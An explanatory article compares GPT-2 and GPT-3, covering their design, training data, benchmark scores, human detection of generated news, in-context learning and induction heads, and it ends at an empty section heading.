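# From GPT-2 to GPT-3: what scaling up parameters and training data changed, and whether scaling follows laws like those of physics

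## The two models and how they were built

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that predict text. The American company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published its description of GPT-3 in May 2020. Their designs are almost the same, but GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI trained it on far more text. GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 did badly or not at all. Comparing the two therefore helps show what scale does to a language model, though the comparison is not a controlled experiment because size and data grew together.

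### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, given all the words before it, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-3 has the same objective. Strictly, both models predict tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues made the tokens with byte-pair encoding, as they describe in the technical paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. This procedure starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring units that often occur together. For GPT-2, the merging continued until the vocabulary held 50,257 tokens. A common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Single bytes stay in the vocabulary, so the model can process any string, including misspellings.

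At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For example, if each word in "The dog chased the cat" is one token, a model might assign the following (invented) probabilities to the words that actually come next.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The dog | chased | 0.05 | 3.00 |
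| The dog chased | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The dog chased the | cat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss is the average surprise over the four predictions, 2.30 nats. Raising *e* to the loss gives the perplexity, which is 10 here. This means that on average the model did as well as one that chooses among ten equally likely tokens at every step. If further training raised the probability of "cat" from 0.20 to 0.40, the loss would fall to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257.

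Researchers measure loss on text held out of training, because a model could lower its loss on training text by memorizing it. They also have to check the unit, because many older benchmarks use perplexity per word, which is not comparable with perplexity per token.

The model calculates the probabilities from the input text in many steps, using parameters that stay fixed during the calculation. Training begins with random parameters. The training program runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and adjusts them all slightly before moving to the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, since the right answer is always the next token in it.

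Radford and colleagues argued that predicting text would teach a model to translate and answer questions, because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of such tasks. In GPT-2's training text they found sentences that quote a French phrase and then give its English meaning, and a model can predict the English half well only if it has learned some translation. A model can learn facts in the same way. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, GPT-2 produced "Charles Darwin" with a probability of 83.4%. Asked for the largest US state by land area, it incorrectly produced "California" with a probability of 59.2%.

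### Giving a trained model a task

The usual way to get a language model to do a particular job was fine-tuning: further training on that task's own examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them with the answers attached. Fine-tuning changes the parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, left the parameters alone and specified every task in the model's input. They distinguished three settings:

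- In a zero-shot test the input holds an instruction in plain language, such as "Translate English to French", and the item to translate.
- A one-shot test adds a single worked example.
- A few-shot test adds several, usually 10 to 100. The limit is the context window, the most text that the model can take into account at once.

In each setting the model continues the text, and the testers score the continuation. For most multiple-choice questions they instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, adjusted for length, and treat the highest-scoring option as its answer. Brown and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean performing a task from instructions or examples in the input. They meant the term to leave open whether the model learns anything new at that moment or only recognizes a kind of task that appeared in its training data.

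The GPT-2 paper uses "zero-shot" more loosely than the GPT-3 paper does. Radford and colleagues called all their tests zero-shot, meaning that they never updated the model's parameters for a task. But for translation and question answering they put example pairs in the input, so those tests would be few-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definition.

### Size and design

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
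| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Width (numbers that represent each token inside the model) | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Context window | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Attention | dense | alternating dense and sparse |
| Text per parameter update | about 0.5 million tokens | 3.2 million tokens |
| Training text | 40 GB from web pages linked on Reddit | filtered Common Crawl, WebText2, two book collections, Wikipedia |
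| Tokens processed in training | not reported | 300 billion |

Both models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 and built as a stack of layers. Each layer first updates each token's representation with information from the tokens before it, a step called attention, and then processes each representation separately. GPT-3 has the same arrangement of these parts as GPT-2, the same tokenization and the same method of setting the initial parameters.

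The exception is attention, which is dense in every layer of GPT-2, so each token can draw on all earlier tokens in the window. GPT-3 alternates dense layers with sparse ones, where a token can draw only on a band of nearby tokens, which takes less computation. Brown and colleagues did not test this change on its own. It probably explains little of the difference between the models, but their results cannot rule out some effect.

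A formula from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study that guided OpenAI's choice of size for GPT-3, shows where the extra parameters went. Leaving aside the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, a transformer of this shape has about

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

parameters. For GPT-2 that comes to 1.47 billion and for GPT-3 to 174 billion. Doubling the number of layers contributed a factor of 2. The width grew 7.7-fold and enters as a square, so it contributed a factor of 59. GPT-3 is deeper than GPT-2, but mostly it is wider.

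Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, can be estimated from the number of parameters and training tokens. Each parameter requires about six operations per token, two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens gives roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The same calculation isn't possible from the GPT-2 paper, because Radford and colleagues did not report how many times training went through the text.

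### The training text

Radford and colleagues wanted text as varied as possible. The obvious source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their early experiments with it turned up a lot of unintelligible text. So they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter pages. They collected the pages behind every outbound link posted up to December 2017 that had earned at least 3 karma (Reddit's measure of approval), 45 million links in all. After they removed duplicates and did some cleaning, the resulting dataset, WebText, held slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. They excluded Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it, and filtered out non-English pages, though about 10 MB of French remained.

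The paper gives WebText's size in bytes, not tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used an extended version, WebText2, which had 22.9 billion tokens in 96 GB of text. At the same ratio, WebText would have about 9.5 billion tokens. GPT-2 had not learned all it could from this data, since its loss on held-out text was still falling when training stopped.

For GPT-3, OpenAI went back to Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish curated text, including GPT-2's training set, WebText, from raw Common Crawl pages. They kept mostly the pages that the classifier scored as similar to the curated text, plus a few low-scoring pages for variety. This filtering and the removal of near-duplicates cut 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. They also added four smaller collections and sampled three of them, WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia, more heavily than their size would warrant.

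| Collection | Share of training mix | Size (billion tokens) | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 410 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Rounding doesn't explain the mismatch in the WebText2 row, where 22% of 300 billion tokens would be 3.5 passes over 19 billion tokens, not 2.9. The 2.9 does fit the 22.9 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues counted.

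The collections hold about 499 billion tokens, roughly 50 times the estimate for WebText. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from them, with some text repeated. More than half of the filtered Common Crawl text was never used, while most of Wikipedia was used at least three times. By word count, 93% of the text was English. Brown and colleagues tried to delete all passages that appeared in the benchmarks they planned to use, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

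OpenAI's researchers disclosed only that the two book collections came from the internet. In a New York copyright case, federal judge Stein (2026) recounted in *Opinion & Order* that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in 2018, and that OpenAI made both collections from them. The company deleted the collections in mid-2022 and later recovered versions of them for the lawsuit. In practice, outsiders cannot replicate GPT-3's training exactly.

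### Why OpenAI built GPT-3

Brown and colleagues objected to fine-tuning for three reasons. It needs a new set of labelled examples for every task. A large model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental regularities in them, so its benchmark score may overstate what it can do. People need far less, often just an instruction or a couple of examples. In-context learning would avoid these problems, but in GPT-2 it worked much worse than fine-tuning.

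Kaplan and colleagues had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks. In-context learning requires a model to hold many skills in its parameters, so Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that this ability would also improve strongly with size. They trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis, giving it about ten times as many parameters as the largest comparable model at the time, which had 17 billion.

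To show a trend across sizes, OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3, used alone, means the largest. All eight have the same context window and trained on 300 billion tokens of text, so differences between them are much easier to attribute to size than differences between GPT-3 and GPT-2. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is closest to GPT-2 in parameter count, but it has half as many layers and trained on the same text as GPT-3.

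The larger models in the series took in more text per update, so the smallest went through roughly 600,000 updates and the largest fewer than 100,000. The model sizes are also unevenly spaced. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before, but the next model, at 175 billion, is more than 13 times as large. When a score is low at 13 billion parameters and high at 175 billion, the series cannot show whether it rose gradually or suddenly between those sizes.

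## What GPT-3 could do that GPT-2 could not

GPT-3 outscored GPT-2 on every test for which OpenAI published results from both models. GPT-2 had already done fairly well on some of these tests but was close to useless on others. Radford and colleagues, who developed GPT-2, called its performance without fine-tuning "still far from use-able" in practical applications.

### Tests that both models took

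| Test | Measure | Worked examples in GPT-2's prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | F1 | none | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory) | exact match, % | some | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| French to English | BLEU | some | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| English to French | BLEU | some | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | accuracy, % | none | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
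| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | accuracy, % | none | 70.7 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Penn Treebank (predicting text) | perplexity per word, lower is better | none | 35.8 | 20.5 | not measured |

Radford and colleagues did not report how many examples they gave GPT-2 for Natural Questions and translation, so those scores do not correspond exactly to any of GPT-3's test settings. The mismatch matters little, because GPT-3 with no examples still beat GPT-2 with examples on all three tests.

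In CoQA, the model receives a passage and the conversation about it so far, and answers the next question, which may be as short as "Why?". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, and the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. If the reference is "three small dogs" and the model answers "three dogs", the shares are 1 and 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8, or 80 on the scale used here. People score about 89. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often used simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Because GPT-2 saw no worked examples, it is fairer to compare it with GPT-3's zero-shot score of 81.5 than with the 85.0 GPT-3 scored with examples. The models also generated answers differently, since GPT-2 took the most probable token at each step while GPT-3 tracked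 four candidate answers, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points.

Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google's search engine, and both models had to answer from memory. GPT-2's 4.1% is poor, but better than the 1.0% from always giving the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where and so on). Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, plus three that he felt he should have got. With examples, GPT-3 scored about twice as high as he did, but it was still wrong seven times out of ten, and a fine-tuned system that could look things up reached 44.5%. Scoring by exact match is also harsh. For the question of who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, the reference answer that Brown and colleagues print is the actress's full birth name with her dates of birth and death, so a plain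 "Della Reese" would not match it.

BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many short runs of words in the machine's version also appear in a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Given 64 example pairs, GPT-3 scored 32.6, and 39.2 from French into English. Scores vary with the program used to compute them, and a second program gave the same English-to-French output 39.9 instead of 32.6. Radford and colleagues did not name the program they used for GPT-2, so a difference of a few points between the papers means little, but a rise from 5 to over 30 is far too large to be explained by the choice of program. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the model's size, because GPT-3's training text also contained much more French.

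In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the preceding sentences. GPT-2 scored 52.7%. Most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it, so Radford and colleagues barred it from answering with very common words, which raised its score to 63.2%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% in the zero-shot test, where it was given no examples. Brown and colleagues mention no such filter for that test. If they used none, GPT-3's gain over GPT-2's unfiltered score is the fairer comparison, and it is nearly 24 points rather than 13. For the few-shot test, where GPT-3 was given several examples, they put a blank at the end of each passage to show that exactly one word was missing. GPT-3 scored 86.4% in this test, but only 72.5% when given a single example, which was worse than with none.

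Winograd items test whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Random guessing scores 50%. Both teams scored the 273 items in the same way, so their results are easier to compare than most, but 132 of the items also appeared in GPT-3's training text in a different format. GPT-3's few-shot score was 88.6% on the full set and 86.2% on the 109 items with no detected overlap, so memorization can account for only a small part of its lead.

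The Penn Treebank test measures how well a model predicts text, which is what both models were trained to do. The fall in perplexity from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3 means the average surprise per word dropped by about 0.56 nats. The dataset contains odd spacing and split contractions left over from older software. Radford and colleagues undid these before testing, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points on such datasets. Brown and colleagues do not mention this step, but its effect is small compared with the 15-point difference between the models.

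OpenAI had meant to repeat more of GPT-2's tests, but found that most of the other text-prediction benchmarks were almost entirely in GPT-3's training data, so Brown and colleagues dropped them. The Penn Treebank didn't have this problem because it predates the modern web. Brown and colleagues also reported no score for summarizing news articles, where GPT-2 had barely beaten a program that picks three sentences at random.

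### Trivia, analogies and invented words

OpenAI published three of GPT-3's better-known results without GPT-2 scores for comparison. One was on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions such as which 20th-century artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with 64 examples. The best fine-tuned model that also answered without searching documents had scored 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system that could search them had scored 68.0%. TriviaQA seems to test the same factual recall as Natural Questions, but with easier questions and more lenient marking, since it accepts many spellings of each answer. In the GPT-3 series, the few-shot score rose gradually from 7.0% for the smallest model to 57.5% at 13 billion parameters.

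The SAT analogies are 374 multiple-choice questions, mostly from the American college entrance exam before 2005. For example, the correct completion of "lull is to trust as" is "cajole is to compliance". Guessing among the five options gets 20%, and the average applicant got 57%. GPT-3 scored 53.7% zero-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 65.2% with 20 examples, so it beat the average applicant only when given examples. Its size also helped mainly when it had examples. GPT-3 beat the 13-billion-parameter model by only one point without examples, but by almost 12 points with 20.

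GPT-2 could also solve some of these analogies. Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, tested it on the same 374 questions by turning each option into a sentence and picking the sentence to which the model gave the highest probability. With default settings it scored 41.4%, or 34.7% under a different scoring formula. When they tuned the wording and the formula on the test questions, the score rose to 57.8%, which they present as an upper bound. They also list a statistical method from 2005 that scored 56.4%, more than GPT-3 scored without examples. GPT-3 was clearly better at analogies than GPT-2, but its score is less surprising than the comparison with college applicants makes it seem.

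For the third ability, Brown and colleagues defined a made-up word and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence, after one human-written demonstration with another invented word. They defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote that two people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went outside for ice cream. GPT-3 formed the past tense itself, and the sentence is a little awkward but makes sense. All five of its sentences were at least plausible, and the researchers left none out, but five sentences are only anecdotal evidence.

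*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can use a new word after reading its definition. It takes Winograd-type items, replaces the decisive word with an invented one, and adds a definition. In one item, the councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because they "plested" violence, where to plest means to be scared of something. The model must decide who "they" are, and has to guess if it cannot use the definition.

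| | No examples | One example | Five examples | Five examples, original word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3 model, Winograd items | 60.3% | 63.6% | 72.9% | 91.1% |
| Largest GPT-3 model, harder Winogrande items | 55.0% | 55.7% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
| People, Winograd items | 91.7% | | | |
| People, Winogrande items | 83.3% | | | |

The three smaller GPT-3 models they tested scored at or near chance. The largest model could use a new word from its definition, but much less reliably than the ten volunteers who supplied the human scores. A model might also pass by working out which familiar word the definition describes. To check this, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 items around concepts with no single English word, such as the Spanish *estrenar*, to wear something for the first time. GPT-3 scored 68% on these with five examples, in the same range as its earlier scores, though 20 items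 is a small sample.

### Telling GPT-3's news articles from real ones

Brown and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize text that the models had written. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles that the news site Newser had published in early 2020, none of which were in the training data, and had each of the eight models in the GPT-3 series write an article of about 200 words for every title and subtitle. They included three earlier news articles in the prompt, because GPT-3 otherwise often treated the headline as a tweet and invented replies to it. To prevent anyone from picking the best output, a program generated five versions and kept the one closest in length to the real article.

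About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles. The researchers excluded those who failed a check question, which left between 57 and 73 per model. Each participant rated 25 articles, about half of them real, on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Accuracy is the share of correct judgements, excluding "I don't know" answers. As a control, other participants judged deliberately bad articles from a 160-million-parameter model, generated with no example articles and more random word choice.

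| Source of the machine-written articles | Detection accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

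Participants could spot the control's bad text, so they were not clicking at random. With GPT-3's articles they did no better than chance, even though they spent more time on the larger models' output. For one article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of judgements were right. In a smaller follow-up using articles of about 500 words modelled on Reuters stories, accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3, against 88% for the control. Accuracy generally fell as the models got larger, although the 350-million-parameter model's articles were harder to detect than those of the model twice its size.

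Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 the same test. They recruited 780 online workers, and each judged five passages of at least 100 words from a single domain. Each model's prompt contained three human-written examples.

| Domain | GPT-2 detection accuracy | GPT-3 detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
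| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

The largest difference was in stories. But readers trying to tell GPT-2's text from human writing were right only eight percentage points more often than chance, so the gap that GPT-3 closed was already small.

These readers were also not very good judges. In a sample of their comments on the GPT-3 task, Clark and colleagues found nearly twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Some readers took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, and others as a sign of a person. The best of three short training exercises raised accuracy to only 55%. So the experiments are good evidence that GPT-3 wrote fluently enough to pass a quick reading, but poor evidence that its articles were as good as human ones, let alone true. GPT-3 had no information about the events behind the headlines and made up the details.

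### Where GPT-3 still failed

GPT-3 did little better than chance on some standard benchmarks. One was ANLI, which tests natural language inference. The model reads a text and decides whether a claim follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a short description of a Las Vegas casino's location and owner leaves open whether the casino is "budget-friendly", so the right answer is "neither". ANLI's creators gathered the items in three rounds, looking for ones that existing models got wrong. Random guessing scores about 33%. With 50 examples, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, and only the last score is convincingly above chance.

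WiC (Word-in-Context) tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task, but none worked well. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller, scored 69.6%.

GPT-3 also did badly on two reading comprehension tests, despite its strong result on CoQA. RACE uses multiple-choice questions from English exams. GPT-3 got 46.8% on the high-school questions and 58.1% on the middle-school ones, while the best fine-tuned models got 90% or more. Examples in the prompt hardly helped. In QuAC, a student asks a teacher questions about a text, and the teacher answers with excerpts from it. GPT-3 scored an F1 of 44.3, about 13 points below an early baseline and 30 below the best fine-tuned model.

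Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was part of the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a first sentence cannot include information from the second. That seems a handicap for comparing two sentences. BERT does not have it, because its representation of each word can draw on the words on both sides. The explanation is plausible, but Brown and colleagues did not test it. The comparison with BERT-Large doesn't settle the question, because that model had also trained on labelled examples of the task.

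GPT-3's longer texts also sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contradicted themselves. The researchers noticed informally that the model had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

### Better or new?

GPT-2 could already do most of what GPT-3 did well, but it did it badly. It did clearly better than guessing on pronouns and analogies, answered some questions about a passage, got more than half of LAMBADA's last words right without a filter, and wrote text that readers often took for human. GPT-3 made these weak abilities usable, along with translation from French. Recall of facts also improved, but whether it became usable depends on the questions. GPT-3 scored a respectable 71.2% on TriviaQA but a poor 29.9% on Natural Questions. Translation from English to French is a borderline case, since GPT-2 did worse than a dictionary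 and one could reasonably say that it couldn't translate into French at all.

Fewer abilities look new: using a word from its definition, three-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words, and perhaps the slight success on the last round of ANLI. OpenAI published no GPT-2 scores for any of these. They look new because smaller GPT-3 models failed or nearly failed at them, but the failures were not always complete. On the invented-word test with five examples, the second-largest model that Eisenschlos and colleagues tried scored 59.9% on the Winograd items, about halfway between guessing and the largest model's 72.9%.

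## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Most of GPT-3's best scores came with worked examples in the prompt, and some abilities that looked new, such as unscrambling words, hardly appeared without them. GPT-2 could already use such examples to some extent. The interpretation of both models' few-shot scores depends on whether the models learn the task from the examples or only use them to identify which task the tester has in mind.

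### What in-context learning is

Suppose someone has ten English sentences with their French translations. Fine-tuning on these pairs would change the model itself, including how it treats every later input. In-context learning instead puts the pairs in the prompt, before the sentence to translate. They affect the output only because the model calculates each prediction from all the text in its context window.

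If the next prompt leaves out the ten pairs, the model therefore behaves as if it had never received them. This also distinguishes in-context learning from memory. GPT-2 could name the author of *The Origin of Species* without the prompt supplying the answer, because training had stored that fact in its parameters.

Brown and colleagues' definition of in-context learning includes following an instruction, but examples demonstrate the task rather than only describing it. They can convey things that a short instruction leaves out, such as how long the answer should be. GPT-3 also had no special training in following instructions. It processed "Translate English to French" as text to continue, and a web page containing that line might well go on with something other than a translation.

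### GPT-2 already did some of it

Radford and colleagues called their translation test of GPT-2 zero-shot, but they put example translations in the prompt to help the model infer the task. Each example was an English sentence, an equals sign and the French sentence. The prompt ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. For Natural Questions, they included sample questions and answers, which showed that answers should be short.

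To get GPT-2 to summarize news articles, Radford and colleagues gave it no examples and only added "TL;DR:" after each article. Internet users often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a summary. GPT-2's summaries were poor even with this hint, but without it the average score for overlap with human summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0 on a scale of 100. Radford and colleagues published no scores for translation or question answering without examples, so it is unclear how much the examples helped with those tasks.

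### How the benefit grew with size

Brown and colleagues averaged scores over 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores in the GPT-3 series. They suggested that larger models may be better at learning from the prompt. Individual tests show this pattern less consistently. The table gives the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, in points, for four of the eight models.

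| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | +0.1 | +4.2 | +26.4 | +58.9 |
| WebQuestions (facts from memory) | +3.7 | +15.0 | +25.3 | +27.1 |
| Natural Questions | +1.1 | +5.3 | +13.2 | +15.3 |
| SuperGLUE (average of eight language tests) | +9.6 | +10.4 | +12.5 | +15.0 |
| SAT analogies | −5.1 | −3.5 | +0.8 | +11.5 |
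| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −6.6 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
| TriviaQA | +2.8 | +12.4 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| French to English | +3.2 | +28.0 | +14.8 | +18.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The gap widened with model size on most of these tests, but not all. On TriviaQA it shrank at the largest size, because the zero-shot score rose by more than 22 points. In translation it was widest at 1.3 billion parameters. Examples made almost no difference to HellaSwag scores at any size. A widening gap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because part of the growth reflects small models scoring close to zero with or without examples, which keeps their gap small.

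LAMBADA doesn't have this problem, since even the smallest model got 42.7% of the last words right with no examples. The fill-in-the-blank format of the few-shot test ("Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob") lowered the smallest model's score by almost 21 points and raised the largest one's by about 10. The model with 2.7 billion parameters already gained 11. With a single example, every model did worse than with none, perhaps because one example isn't enough to make the pattern clear.

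The figure for the smallest model may be unreliable. Its one-shot and few-shot entries are identical to the last digit on LAMBADA and more than a dozen other tests, so some of its few-shot entries may be one-shot results. But the next model up, with 350 million parameters, has different one-shot and few-shot entries and still lost 14 points, so the pattern doesn't depend on the smallest model's figure.

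### Unscrambling words

Brown and colleagues designed five tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text. In each task, the model has to recover a common English word of 5 to 14 letters from a distorted version. They used 10,000 words per task and put 100 solved examples in the few-shot prompts.

| Task | Example | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, 100 examples | 13-billion model, 100 examples |
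|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% | 27.3% |
| Anagram, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% | 25.6% |
| Rotate the letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Anagram, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

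These tasks are harder for a language model than for a person because the model receives tokens, not letters. A scrambled word breaks into different tokens from the original, so the model must have learned how its tokens are spelled. Removing symbols is probably the easiest task because the symbols split the word into single letters that are still in the right order. No model in the series could reverse words, and increasing the parameter count from 13 to 175 billion did not help.

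Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seems to learn these tasks from the prompt, since it can rarely do them without examples and they are unlikely to have appeared in its training data. They could not confirm that the tasks were absent, and the poor results without examples may be partly due to the wording of the prompts. Their sample prompts give the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word, for words with inserted symbols and for reversed words. This is misleading for inserted symbols, because the letters are not scrambled, and it may have lowered GPT-3's score of 8.3% without examples. A single example makes the task clear, which may account for much of the rise to 45.4%. The misleading instruction less easily explains why 99 more examples added another 22 points.

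### Induction heads

The attention step in each layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers. A head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that one kind of head accounts for much of in-context learning. They demonstrated it on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley". When "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head works as follows (treating each word as one token):

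1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied into each token's representation some information about the token just before it. The representation of "Dursley" therefore includes the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "Mrs", with this information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "Dursley" and gives that position a high weight.
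3. The head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises the probability that the model assigns to it as the next token.

Here the prediction is wrong, because "Potter" follows the third "Mrs". The rule usually helps because text often repeats itself. It also works for tokens that have never appeared together before, so it does not rely on a stored table of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing whether they can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The mechanism needs at least two layers because step 2 uses the result of step 1. GPT-2 seems to have a variant in which the earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and passes on its position, and the later head moves one place forward.

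Copying a surname is far from learning a task, but some induction heads also match things that are only similar. In a model with about 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "July bird: 0", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, such as a month and a fruit or a month and an animal. At the colon of a new line, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, whose number was the right answer. This is close to what a model needs for few-shot classification. Another head matched words with their translations in an earlier sentence.

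To measure in-context learning in general, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Later tokens are easier to predict if the model makes good use of what came before. They followed 34 models through training and have three main pieces of evidence:

- Induction heads formed early, in the same short stretch of training in which this measure rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In one-layer models neither happened.
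- When they changed the design so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models also became good at in-context learning, and deeper models did so earlier in training.
- When they removed induction heads from small trained models, in-context learning fell sharply. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of it disappeared.

By far the best evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes from removing them and measuring how much of that learning is lost, but "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not report this test for its largest models. For those models, the paper rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and only correlational. Larger models have more heads, so other mechanisms could form at the same time as induction heads and contribute more.

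Later work supports both the mechanism and the caution. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all induction heads in three newer language models as they predicted artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also dropped sharply in the 3-billion-parameter model but stayed above chance, so something besides induction heads was contributing to that model's predictions. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how an induction head forms in a simplified transformer. The training time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples the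 time. This result may not hold for full-sized language models.

Induction heads probably do not explain the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. They form within the first 5 billion or so training tokens, and all the GPT-3 models trained on 60 times as many. The 0.4-nat improvement was also about the same for models of very different sizes, even though few-shot scores rise greatly with size. These findings are compatible because larger models already predict the 50th token better, so the same further improvement may be harder to achieve, and because an average over all text can hide large changes on particular tasks. Larger models may learn more from examples because they are better at matching things that are similar but not identical, but Olsson and colleagues did not show this.

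### What the training text contributes

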